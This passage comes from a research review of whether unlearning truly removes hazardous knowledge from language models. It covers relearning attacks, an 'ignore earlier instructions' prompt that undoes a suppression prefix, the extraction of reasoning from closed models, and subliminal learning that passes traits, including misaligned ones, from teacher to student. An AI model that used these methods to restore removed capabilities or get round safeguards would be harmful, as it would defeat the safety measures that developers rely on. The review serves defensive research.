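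The team next fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps. This attack used 0.4% as many tokens as the reference model's original training. The two students had been almost indistinguishable before the attack, but the one that began as the reference model recovered Korean much faster than the one that began with random weights, which learned it about as slowly as the oracle did.

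A toy network shows how this can happen. Suppose its output is the product of two weights, a × b, where b stands for stored knowledge and a for the connection that lets the knowledge show. One model has a = 0 and b = 10, and another has a = 0 and b = 0.1. Both output zero. An attacker who wants an output of 1 minimises

L = ½(ab − 1)²

The gradient for a is (ab − 1) · b, so with a learning rate of 0.01, the first step raises a by 0.01 × b. In the first model, a becomes 0.1 and the output becomes 1, so the attack succeeds in one step. In the second, a becomes 0.001 and the output becomes 0.0001, and the model needs about 300 steps to get halfway to the target. The two networks represented the same function, but the first still contained the knowledge, which had only been disconnected.

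Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in their arithmetic models, which had trained on about 100 million tokens of equations and word problems. The reference model learned all four operations, and the oracle learned only addition and subtraction. The attack used about 2 million tokens and brought even the oracle to roughly 50% accuracy on multiplication and division. These problems used whole numbers up to 20, which leaves only 400 pairs to multiply, so an attacker can teach much of the table from scratch. The evidence for hidden knowledge is therefore the gap between the students' relearning curves.

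This is stronger evidence against output-based unlearning than the failures of GradDiff or NPO, which could have been due to badly chosen losses. It is hard to think of a better training target than an oracle's outputs. But the experiment tested only training on outputs, and only on texts from the same sources as the original training data. It did not test methods such as CIR, which control where in the network the change is made.

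### Unlearning the teacher first

A developer who already had an oracle could release it without distilling it. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the oracle with a teacher unlearned using GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU, and distilled that teacher into a network with random weights. They call this unlearn-and-distill. The student trained on the same mixture of texts as the original model, including the Korean or the multiplication problems, for the same number of steps.

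MaxEnt left little Korean in the teacher's predictions for the student to copy. It raised the teacher's prediction loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. A model that gave every one of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 12.45, so the teacher was close to guessing at random. RMU worked less well, raising the English loss by at least 0.5 at every learning rate the team tried.

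The table shows the accuracy of the arithmetic teachers. RMU has two rows because no single learning rate gave a good balance.

| Teacher | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| GradDiff | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| MaxEnt | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| RMU, lower learning rate | 75.8% | 22.8% |
| RMU, higher learning rate | 44.3% | 2.5% |

Distillation made the models more resistant to relearning than unlearning alone did, and in some cases nearly as resistant as a model trained on filtered data. An exception was the arithmetic student of the RMU teacher, which relearned quickly. In the table, that teacher still answers more than a fifth of the multiplication and division problems correctly, so it may have passed some of that skill to the student. Stronger unlearning removes the skill, but it also leaves the teacher with much less addition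 and subtraction ability to pass on.

A teacher model could fail every test question and still leak knowledge to its student through the probabilities it assigns to answers it never gives. The team saw a similar problem when they tried to remove a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees. The distilled student was vulnerable to relearning, which they say filtering the training data would have prevented.

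A teacher model can be useful even if it still has the knowledge, as long as its outputs don't reveal it. In *DUET* (2026), the teacher is an ordinary model with an optimised prefix in its prompt that stops it answering questions about Harry Potter. The prefix cut its score on 500 questions from 39.99 to 4.52, but a prompt telling the model to ignore earlier instructions brought the score back to 37.62. A student trained to imitate the teacher kept a low score under the same prompt because its behaviour didn't depend on a prefix. This tested only prompting, and a model that resists a prompt can still relearn quickly when fine-tuned.

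### Damaging the old weights instead of discarding them

Training a new network from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a compromise called UNDO, short for unlearn-noise-distill-on-outputs. The student starts as a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher:

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_teacher + α · β · N

N is random noise of the kind normally used to initialise a network. α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the old weights that is replaced, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0 the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and with α = 1 it keeps none of the teacher's weights.

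Take a weight of 0.050 in the English–Korean model, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1. In a layer that connects 320 inputs to 1,280 outputs, N lies between about −0.061 and 0.061. If it happens to be 0.040, the new weight is

0.4 × 0.050 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.040 = 0.0200 + 0.0024 = 0.0224

Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the old weight. When the team varied both settings, α had a large effect on resistance to relearning and β had little.

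Shrinking the weights does not erase anything by itself, because with β = 0 anyone could reverse the damage exactly by dividing every weight by 1 − α. The protection must therefore come from the next stage, in which the team distilled the undamaged teacher into the damaged copy, the student. This training rebuilds the student's abilities from the teacher's outputs and moves the weights to new values. The team stopped when the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained material, or after one pass through the original training data.

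To compare settings, they define a robustness ratio:

R = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

Each P is a model's performance on the unwanted skill after a relearning attack. P_unlearned is the score of a model that has only had ordinary unlearning, and P_filtered is the score of one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. If the unlearned model scores 80% after an attack, the filtered model 50% and the UNDO model 62%, then R is (62 − 80) / (50 − 80), or 0.6, meaning UNDO has closed 60% of the gap. A ratio of 1 would mean that the UNDO model resists relearning as well as the filtered model does.

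The team tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, with five random seeds for each. Higher values gave more resistance but needed longer distillation. In the language experiment, robustness rose roughly in line with compute, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. In arithmetic, the benefit became meaningful only from about α = 0.55. The team reports that a robustness ratio of 50% took about 30% as much compute as retraining. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's resistance with 60–80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the original training data.

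Lee and colleagues measure compute by counting training steps, which overstates the saving because each distillation step also has to run the teacher on the same text. Working backwards through a network to find the gradients takes about twice as much computation as running it forwards, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third to the computation in each step. On that estimate, 60–80% of the steps would take about 80–107% of the computation.

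UNDO also needs a model that has already been trained. A developer who trains on everything and then uses UNDO would pay for nearly two training runs, instead of the one needed if the data is filtered first. UNDO makes more sense for a model that already exists, or for a developer who was going to distil the model anyway. Companies often distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and unlearning the teacher first adds little to the cost. But Lee and colleagues used students the same size as their teachers, so they have not directly tested UNDO with a smaller student.

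### The WMDP experiment

For WMDP, the team unlearned biosecurity or cybersecurity from Gemma-2-2B with MaxEnt or RMU. They then made a copy of the unlearned model with every weight multiplied by 0.75 and no noise added (UNDO with α = 0.25 and β = 0). They distilled the unlearned model into this copy on about 300 million tokens, mostly educational web pages and encyclopedia articles. That is 0.015% of the roughly 2 trillion tokens Gemma was originally trained on.

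UNDO slowed relearning for both subjects and both unlearning methods. The team tested it against all seven kinds of attack, each at several learning rates, including attacks they did not run in full on the competing methods. This makes the comparison fairer than many in which the inventors of a defence also choose the attacks.

The gain came with an average drop of 4.88 points on MMLU, so UNDO had no clear lead over SAM and RepNoise. The team's explanation is that the distillation was too short, and their results at other settings support this.

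| α | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the value used to compare methods in the language and arithmetic experiments, Gemma did no better than guessing. Repairing the small models at that setting took about 35% as much data as their original training in the language experiments and about 20% in the arithmetic ones. If Gemma needed a similar share, distillation would take 400–700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as many as were used.

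Lee and colleagues expect large developers to have enough compute and data for this, and perhaps better distillation methods. That is plausible, since such companies routinely do training runs of this size. But the strongest results come from models with very basic abilities. The English–Korean model had a loss of 4.94 on English, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 140. It is still unknown whether a strong version of UNDO can remove a hazardous subject from a capable model while keeping its other abilities.

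### Can robust unlearning be cheap?

In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee, speaking for himself and not for his co-authors on this work, suspects that nobody will find an unlearning method that is robust and needs little compute. He also suspects that "the goal itself may be incoherent" given how neural networks learn.

Lee argues that a network learns whatever weights help it predict text, and that the same weights end up supporting many abilities. He sees a capability as a by-product of this shared structure, with no separate part to cut out. Ordinary unlearning changes the weights only slightly and leaves most of the structure in place, and the easiest way for an attacker's training to reduce its loss is to reconnect what remains. Real removal would mean rebuilding the structure, and the work required would depend on how much of it has to change.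 Lee therefore thinks that a developer must either keep the model from learning the capability or damage the model enough to destroy what supports it. Damage alone is not enough in his view, because the developer must also repair the model and check that the capability does not return.

He makes an exception for future models that are sparse and fully interpretable, and for methods that change the original training so that a subject stays in a chosen set of weights. He also accepts that suppression may be enough against a weaker attacker. He says he has no formal argument for his assumption about how fine-tuning restores capabilities.

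The experiments support only part of this. Oracle matching shows that the right outputs do not guarantee removal, but it tested only one way of changing the weights, so it cannot show that every low-compute method will fail. The nearly linear relationship between compute and robustness in the language experiment is consistent with the idea that removal takes more compute as more structure changes. However, UNDO shrinks every weight by the same fraction, including those that have nothing to do with Korean, so the compute it needs to repair the whole network is weak evidence of how much would be needed after targeted damage. When readers suggested targeting the noise, the team agreed that this was promising and could make UNDO much faster.

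Korean is also difficult to remove because a language involves thousands of words and grammatical patterns. In an online discussion of the paper, a team member distinguished a capability's breadth from how widely it is spread through the weights, and suggested that single facts may be easier to target because networks often store them in particular places.

CIR is the best evidence for that possibility. Sondej and Yang used it to unlearn a set of WMDP facts from an 8-billion-parameter model in about five minutes on one processor, while an UNDO run on Gemma took about seven hours. Most of the biosecurity facts stayed forgotten under attack, which is evidence against Lee's claim if that claim covers every kind of knowledge.

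It does not refute him, though, because the attacks were different. Lee and colleagues retrained their models directly on the missing subject, whereas the attacker in Sondej and Yang's test never trained on the tested facts, all of which were in the forget set. Even so, CIR used alone still allowed some recovery when Xiao and colleagues retested it. The evidence so far is compatible with the view that removing listed facts takes little compute, while removing broad skills takes a lot.

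The two teams also seem to disagree about damaging the model. Sondej and Yang allowed CIR to raise the model's loss on ordinary text by up to 1%, ten times their usual limit, and got almost no extra protection against fine-tuning. The extra unlearning kept lowering the model's probability of producing hazardous answers, but this effect did not last. CIR's extra damage remained in the finished model, where an attacker's training could repair it and recover the hazardous facts at the same time. Lee's method, UNDO, instead repairs the damage before release, using a teacher that does not display the unwanted skill. The teams agree that such repairs require a lot of computation. Sondej and Yang designed CIR to avoid them because, in their experience, a broken model was prohibitively slow to fix.

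A newer experiment comes close to oracle matching in a full-sized model. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Zephyr-7B on text it generated itself, using the token probabilities of one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models as the target. To compare the result with an RMU version of Zephyr, they fine-tuned both on school mathematics problems. The biosecurity scores below come from the version of WMDP that does not show the model a lettered list of answers, and the last column averages four general tests.

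| Model | Biosecurity before fine-tuning | Biosecurity after fine-tuning | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered teacher | 24.6% | 25.2% | 42.2% |
| Zephyr with RMU | 28.1% | 36.3% | 56.9% |
| Zephyr trained to match the teacher | 31.3% | 32.0% | 51.4% |

Zephyr started from its old weights, so on Lee's account it should still have been able to relearn biology quickly. Its score hardly moved, but mathematics problems provide little training signal for relearning biology. Shang and colleagues did not fine-tune it on biology texts, the attack that exposed the weakness of the oracle-matched student. Their result suggests that matching a filtered teacher protects against accidental recovery better than RMU does. The student also began nearly seven points above its teacher, so it had not fully matched the teacher's lack of biology knowledge.

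### Does this improve on filtering the data?

When the team presented the work on an online forum, one reader questioned whether unlearn-and-distill really differs from data filtering. He argued that RMU behaves roughly like a rule that produces noise when a text looks hazardous and otherwise leaves the model's predictions alone, so distilling from an RMU model amounts to using it as a filter. A developer could instead train a small classifier to spot hazardous text and distil from the original model, either skipping the tokens the classifier flags or replacing the teacher's predictions there with noise.

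Addie Foote, who ran the WMDP experiments, replied that a filter can check only the text, while the student learns from the teacher's predictions. Suppose a developer wants to hide that a company has a data centre in one town, and removes every sentence that mentions it. A harmless sentence about the company's data centre in a second town stays in the training data. Where that sentence names the second town, a teacher that has learned about both will also give the first town a high probability, so the student will learn about the first data centre from a sentence that never mentions it. In a preliminary experiment with simple children's stories, the team found that filtering the texts used for distillation did not stop the student from learning the unwanted material. Filtering did work for Korean and English, which seldom appear in similar contexts.

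This is a good objection to filtering the texts while keeping a knowledgeable teacher, but it may also apply to unlearned teachers. The reader pointed out that RMU is designed to leave predictions on harmless text almost unchanged, so an RMU teacher might still reveal the first town. He was only about 60% sure of this. Foote thought the small remaining differences could matter a great deal, but the team had not tested this. One could compare the two methods directly by distilling the same original model both ways and then attacking the two students.

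The team's second argument was that unlearning needed only a tiny labelled sample of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. The reader's proposed classifier would largely avoid this problem, because it would learn from an equally small sample and then label the rest automatically. Running it on the whole training set would still take some compute, though a small classifier might be enough.

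Their third argument was that unlearning lets a developer check the result before starting the long training run. If the unlearned teacher still helps with a hazardous task, the developer can repeat the unlearning, whereas the effects of a data filter can be seen only after the new model has trained. Filtering may also miss a capability that arises from a combination of harmless texts, but a developer who sees that capability in the teacher can try to suppress it there. The reader doubted that these checks would be reliable. An unlearned teacher may behave well on a developer's tests and still accurately predict hazardous passages in the training data, and the student copies those predictions. A developer would need to measure the teacher's outputs on such passages as well as its answers to questions.

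The reader also found UNDO's results disappointing. He had hoped for nearly complete robustness with 1% of the original training compute, and thought 30% was far too much for half the benefit. The team answered that developers previously could not choose a point between ordinary unlearning and full retraining. He later conceded that a light version of UNDO, using perhaps 10% of the compute, could be a useful trial before a developer commits to a full distillation.

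Distillation may have needed so much compute partly because of how these experiments were set up. One reader had expected it to take about a tenth as much compute as training from scratch, and Foote was also surprised that it took about the same amount. She suggested that the original models had trained too briefly, so retraining took little compute by comparison, or that a different distillation setting would have been faster. If either explanation is right, distillation could compare much better with filtering for a large model, where the original training takes far longer.

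## Distilling from a teacher that still has the knowledge

Foote's example of the two data centres points to a wider risk, because a student can learn things from its teacher's outputs that are never mentioned in the training text. A developer who has removed a capability from a model could therefore accidentally restore it by training the model on another model's outputs.

How much of the removed knowledge the student regains depends partly on what the teacher's outputs reveal. The outputs may contain the knowledge openly or only answer questions about unrelated subjects, or the teacher may have been through unlearning that left traces of it. It may also matter whether the teacher and student started from the same weights, as a model and its fine-tuned copy do.

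| What the student learns from | Same starting weights | Different starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that show the knowledge | The student learns it | The student learns it |
| Outputs on unrelated subjects | Preferences pass to the student, and in a small network so did the ability to recognise digits | Preferences sometimes pass, usually more weakly |
| Outputs of an unlearned teacher | Attackers recovered most forgotten image labels by retraining the teacher itself | Attackers recovered some of the labels, even with a student of a different design |

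### Closed models as teachers

If the teacher's outputs contain the removed knowledge, the student's starting weights hardly matter, because the student can learn from that text as it would from any other. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls this kind of distillation an industry standard and describes Nvidia's Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and the Olmo models from a mix of open and closed ones. A developer who filters hazardous subjects out of the original training data therefore also has to check any training text that later comes from a stronger model.

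The companies that run closed models object when others distill those models without permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) calls this adversarial distillation. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate that the American companies treat such campaigns as a breach of their terms of service.

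Developers also regard adversarial distillation as a safety problem. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) warns that a distilled model may have the original's core abilities without its safety measures. OpenAI made the same argument at more length in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026). A model that finds software vulnerabilities is useful to both defenders and attackers. OpenAI's models have safeguards against dangerous requests, but they still have the capability, so a student can copy the skill without the safeguards.

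OpenAI tested how much a student gains from seeing a teacher's full reasoning, the steps a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI shows users only a summary of this reasoning. According to the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), the teacher was a model of the GPT-6 Astra class, which did programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained two copies of one student model on the results, one with the summaries and the other with the full reasoning. It then gave both a little reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and tested their hacking ability. The scores below, in per cent, come from the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens.

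| Test and stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6 | 38.4 |

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in software such as browsers. Although the teacher had been doing authorised work, the student trained on its full reasoning became better at attacking software than the one trained on summaries. OpenAI concludes that large amounts of such reasoning teach skills that extend beyond the original tasks. But when the students could use only about 16,000 tokens, the one trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, 18.0% against 13.6%. The comparison also measures only what full reasoning adds to summaries, which may themselves have taught the student a good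 deal.

Developers of closed models are making their models' reasoning harder to extract. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's defences at release and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra's. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the data collected by distillers by 90–99%. Hiding the reasoning may protect less than these figures suggest. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that, after further reinforcement learning, a student's reasoning improved as much from simple attacks using easily available outputs as from attacks that extract the full hidden text. None of these defences applies to a teacher whose weights are public.

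### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Asking the teacher only about harmless subjects may not be enough to keep the knowledge out of the student. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls, then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the lists. That copy came to prefer owls too.

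They called the effect subliminal learning. Researchers have since reproduced it with computer code and written reasoning in place of numbers, and with traits more worrying than a favourite animal, including misaligned behaviour. When Hadley and Gultepe (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, the student named the teacher's favourite animal in almost all of its answers.

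Cloud and colleagues explained this with a result about two networks that start from the same weights, θ₀. Suppose that one small training step gives the teacher its trait and moves its weights by Δ:

θ_T = θ₀ + Δ, where Δ = −η_T · ∇L_trait

The student starts at θ₀ and trains on something else. It learns to match the teacher's outputs h on unrelated inputs, with half the squared difference as its loss:

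L_match = ½ · ‖h(θ) − h(θ_T)‖²

Let J be the matrix that records how much each of these outputs changes when each weight changes. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One gradient step with learning rate η then moves the student's weights by

Δ_S ≈ η · JᵀJΔ

To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply the two movements together:

Δ · Δ_S ≈ η · ‖JΔ‖²

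The right-hand side is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. For steps small enough to ignore curvature, the student can therefore move towards the teacher or sideways, but never away. The trait loss changes by about −(η/η_T) · ‖JΔ‖², so it falls or stays level even though the student never trained on the trait.

In this example, a network has two weights, a and b, which both start at zero, and its trait output is 3a + b. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the teacher's weights to (0.3, 0.1), which raises its trait output to 1. The student uses the same learning rate but trains only on the teacher's unrelated output.

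| Unrelated output | Teacher's value | Student's step | Student's trait output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + 2b | 0.5 | (0.05, 0.10) | 0.25 |
| −a − 2b | −0.5 | (0.05, 0.10) | 0.25 |
| a − 2b | 0.1 | (0.01, −0.02) | 0.01 |
| a − 3b | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the second row, the unrelated output falls as the trait grows, but the student still gains the trait because the same weights produce this inverse relationship in both networks. The student fails to gain the trait only in the last row, where the teacher's new trait left the unrelated output unchanged.

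### Many small steps

Real training takes thousands of steps, and after the first one the student is no longer at θ₀. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked whether the effect persists. They used a small network with 13 outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and trained only on images of random noise, learning to match the teacher's three spare outputs. Over 100 runs, it still classified an average of 55% of test digits correctly, with a range of 26% to 76%. Guessing would give 10%.

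At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's update with the one that would have improved its digit recognition. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but they agreed slightly on 78% of the steps. The student had learned the digits from this small but persistent overlap. When the researchers removed it from every update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still matched the spare outputs just as well.

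In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that in networks like this, the student learns more of the skill when the teacher has more spare outputs, since each gives the student another view of the teacher's internal features. Random noise also transfers more of the skill than structured images do, because it activates a wider range of those features. So, at least in these small networks, choosing queries that look as unlike the forbidden subject as possible would not help a developer keep the skill out of the student.

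The algebra also applies to unlearning, because an unlearned model and its original are two versions of one network. A retain loss like RMU's, which keeps the two close together on harmless text, in effect makes the original a teacher that still has the hazardous knowledge. To first order, training the unlearned model to match the original's harmless outputs moves its weights back towards the original's. The same would happen if a developer later repaired an unlearned model by distilling from the original on safe subjects. This may not restore the hazardous knowledge, because unlearning takes many steps and the result above holds only for small ones, but it is a reason to test the model again after such a repair.

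### Why a new network seemed safe

The argument depends on both networks having the same J. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs respond differently to changes in those weights. Suppose that in a new student the unrelated output is still a + 2b, but the trait output is 3a − 2b. Matching the teacher's 0.5 still moves the weights by (0.05, 0.10), but the trait output now changes by 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05. The student moves slightly away from the trait, though with other starting weights it could just as easily have moved towards it.

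In experiments, Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass preferences between models that had started from different random weights, which suggested that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share the same initial weights. If so, a developer could distil a knowledgeable teacher into a randomly initialised network, using harmless text, and expect the hidden knowledge not to transfer. This would help unlearn-and-distill, because its teacher may still have knowledge that doesn't appear in its outputs.

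Three different explanations published in 2026 support that view. Li, Ying and colleagues conclude from a calculation and tests with small networks that shared starting weights are a strict prerequisite.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that in language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, an instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to a model's activations. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the number lists used for training, the students hardly picked up the preference. Without this removal, the students learned a closely aligned vector, and cancelling it removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. Different models represent cats by different vectors, so numbers that pass the preference to one model may not pass it to another. For instance,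 OLMo's cat vector made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model instructed to love cats.

Hadley and Gultepe argue that the link between owls and particular numbers is a meaningless accident of a network's weights. If so, adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights should create more such accidents and strengthen the effect, whereas noise should weaken a meaningful link. The noise strengthened the effect by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. Networks that start from different weights would have different accidental links, so Hadley and Gultepe conclude that the effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. They tested this only indirectly, since all of their students were copies of their teachers.

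### Transfer between different models

In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo tested the requirement in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They compared small language models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data, the data itself, their size or their design. To isolate the effect of starting weights, they first had to retrain some models, because a published set that was supposed to have different starting weights did not.

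In the main experiments, a teacher biased towards one animal wrote lists of numbers, and students trained on the filtered lists. Control students trained on lists from an unbiased teacher. The table gives the share of students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control, and the median gain among only those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
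|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Preferences passed from teacher to student in every condition, including between models with nothing obvious in common. Among Pythia models with different weights and data order, 19% of students were above every control, whereas chance would rarely have produced more than about 2%. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights. This is consistent with the algebra, which guarantees an effect when the starting weights are shared but doesn't cover other cases.

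But sharing the teacher's starting weights does help, at least in Pythia, where students built from the same model as the teacher gained far more and far more often. Most students built from a different model gained nothing detectable, and the medians exclude them. The strongest Pythia results also tended to need long training that damaged the student's language ability. In OLMo, sharing the starting weights made no clear difference once the data differed. These results therefore disagree with the earlier accounts mostly on whether shared starting weights are required. Blank and colleagues similarly claimed that transfer requires an adaptive optimiser, which scales the update to each weight separately, but Tang and colleagues got transfer without one.

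Tang and colleagues also tested distillation from the teacher's probabilities, which is closer to what Lee and colleagues did. They had each student write continuations of ordinary text, removed any that mentioned the animal, and trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. The preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, the largest of which had 6.9 billion parameters. It was not consistently stronger when the student and teacher were the same model. Training repeatedly on a few hundred texts produced about 90% of the effect of using 20,000.

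Much of the signal behind this transfer was visible in the teacher's next-token probabilities. The bear-loving teacher ranked bear-related words among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did, even in texts that never mentioned bears. When Tang and colleagues left 43 animal-name tokens out of the loss, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained between one small Pythia model and a larger one. As in Foote's example, filtering the text had not removed the signal from the teacher's probabilities.

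It is also hard to predict which teacher-student pairs are at risk. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. In 13 of the 30 pairings, a teacher from a different model had more influence than one made from the student's own base model. A developer who finds no transfer in one pair therefore has little evidence about other pairs.

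Training data may still carry a teacher's trait when the student doesn't pick it up. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the instruction that best explained a set of number lists. In 18 of 20 attempts, they recovered an instruction that named the teacher's favourite animal. Their method also worked on some lists that had no effect on the student, and changing how the student was trained could then make the preference appear.

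### From preferences to facts

It is much less certain that hazardous knowledge can transfer this way. A student that picks up a preference for owls already had knowledge of owls, and the training only made it more likely to mention them. If Blank and colleagues are right that a single vector accounts for most of the effect, the same mechanism is unlikely to transfer thousands of separate facts about pathogens. Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in models with 160 million parameters, and warn that other traits may behave differently.

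This is reassuring for a student trained on filtered data, which would have to learn the facts from its teacher, but an unlearned student may still have them. Much of RMU's effect comes from shifting activations in one direction, and the opposite shift might restore a good part of the knowledge. Subliminal learning seems well suited to passing on such a shift. If so, harmless outputs from the original model would be a greater danger to an unlearned copy than to a filtered model, though none of these studies tested an unlearned student.

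The digit experiments are the main evidence that more than a preference can pass from teacher to student, since recognising handwriting is a real skill that the student began without. But the student never trained its ten digit outputs, which worked only because they had started out identical to the teacher's, an advantage few other students would have. With new random outputs, even a perfect copy of the teacher's internal features would have produced nonsense. The token "owl" already has the same meaning in two language models trained on similar text, which may be why preferences can pass between them without a shared start, but this doesn't show that detailed knowledge can.

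### Unlearned teachers that leak

Sui, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships*, tested distillation from image classifiers that had been through unlearning. They took five classes from each of several image collections and used eight methods to make a network forget half of the training pictures in those classes. They then used the network to label a mixture of forgotten and new pictures, and trained a student on those labels. In a second version, meant for open-weight models, they also retrained the unlearned network on the labels that it and the student agreed on most confidently.

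The table gives accuracy for some of the methods. The first three columns of numbers are for forgotten pictures, and the last is for new pictures after the open-weight attack.

| Pictures and unlearning method | Unlearned network | Student | Open-weight attack | New pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SalUn | 11.7% | 61.5% | 99.7% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, sparse weights | 15.4% | 23.1% | 33.8% | 47.9% |
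| CIFAR-100, SalUn | 22.7% | 35.8% | 94.5% | 56.4% |
| Pets, boundary unlearning | 8.4% | 85.6% | 96.0% | 84.6% |
| Flowers, random labels | 15.0% | 56.7% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

The flower student had a different architecture from its teacher, so the leak did not depend on shared weights. Sui and colleagues summarise their results as "precise forgetting, easy recalling". Methods that did little damage to the teacher's other knowledge, such as SalUn, left its other labels reliable enough to help the student correct the wrong ones.

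These figures exaggerate how much the unlearned networks retained of the forgotten pictures. Only half the pictures in each class were forgotten, and a network never trained on that half would still have recognised many of them. Siddiqui and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing unusual aeroplanes and comparing every network with an oracle. Here, unlearning had also pushed the networks towards wrong labels, such as labelling a cat as something else, and part of the recovery may just have reversed that.

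The new pictures are a rough check because they went through the same attack. On CIFAR-100, the open-weight attack reached 94.5% on forgotten pictures and 56.4% on new ones. The weights probably still held information about those particular forgotten pictures. The five forgotten classes may have been easier than average, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 38 points. The students that learned only from outputs showed no sign of such information on either CIFAR collection, where SalUn's forgotten pictures scored lower than the new ones.

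Ordinary distillation also leaked very little. When Sui and colleagues left out the step that selects confident labels, the student distilled from the boundary-unlearned network on the pet dataset recognised only 12.8% of the forgotten pictures, and the SalUn student recognised 10.8%. The recovery came from a deliberate attack, on pictures that the attacker already had. A developer who distils an unlearned teacher in good faith faces a smaller risk, but not always a negligible one. For example, the student that Lee and colleagues distilled from an RMU teacher relearned arithmetic quickly.

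### Testing removed knowledge directly

A direct test of whether capability removal survives distillation would train one filtered student and one unlearned student on harmless subjects, using outputs from a teacher that still has the removed knowledge. Any further training can change a test score, so matching control students would learn from a teacher that never had the knowledge. Researchers would then compare the WMDP scores of all the students and run relearning attacks on each one. None of these studies made that comparison.

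Lee and colleagues' preliminary experiment with children's stories came close to this setup, since they filtered the texts but not the teacher. Tang and colleagues' results suggest why filtering the texts failed there but worked for Korean. Children's stories are much alike, so a teacher can often give the unwanted words some probability, whereas an English sentence almost never makes a Korean word likely. Hazardous biology probably lies between the two. A teacher would have far more chances to reveal it on a text about ordinary microbiology than on a cookery book.

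OpenAI's experiment is the nearest equivalent for students that learn from text alone. Its student became better at exploiting software after learning from work meant to be defensive. But nobody had removed the student's hacking ability beforehand, and attack and defence in computer security share so many skills that some transfer was to be expected. The result cannot show whether a model with no knowledge of virology would learn it from a stronger model's essays on plant biology.

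Developers who distil from the teacher's probabilities could leave hazardous terms out of the loss, as Tang and colleagues did with animal names. They needed 43 tokens to cover ten animals. A list for virology would be far longer and would include many words used in the harmless biology that the student is supposed to learn.

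## Filtering the knowledge out before training

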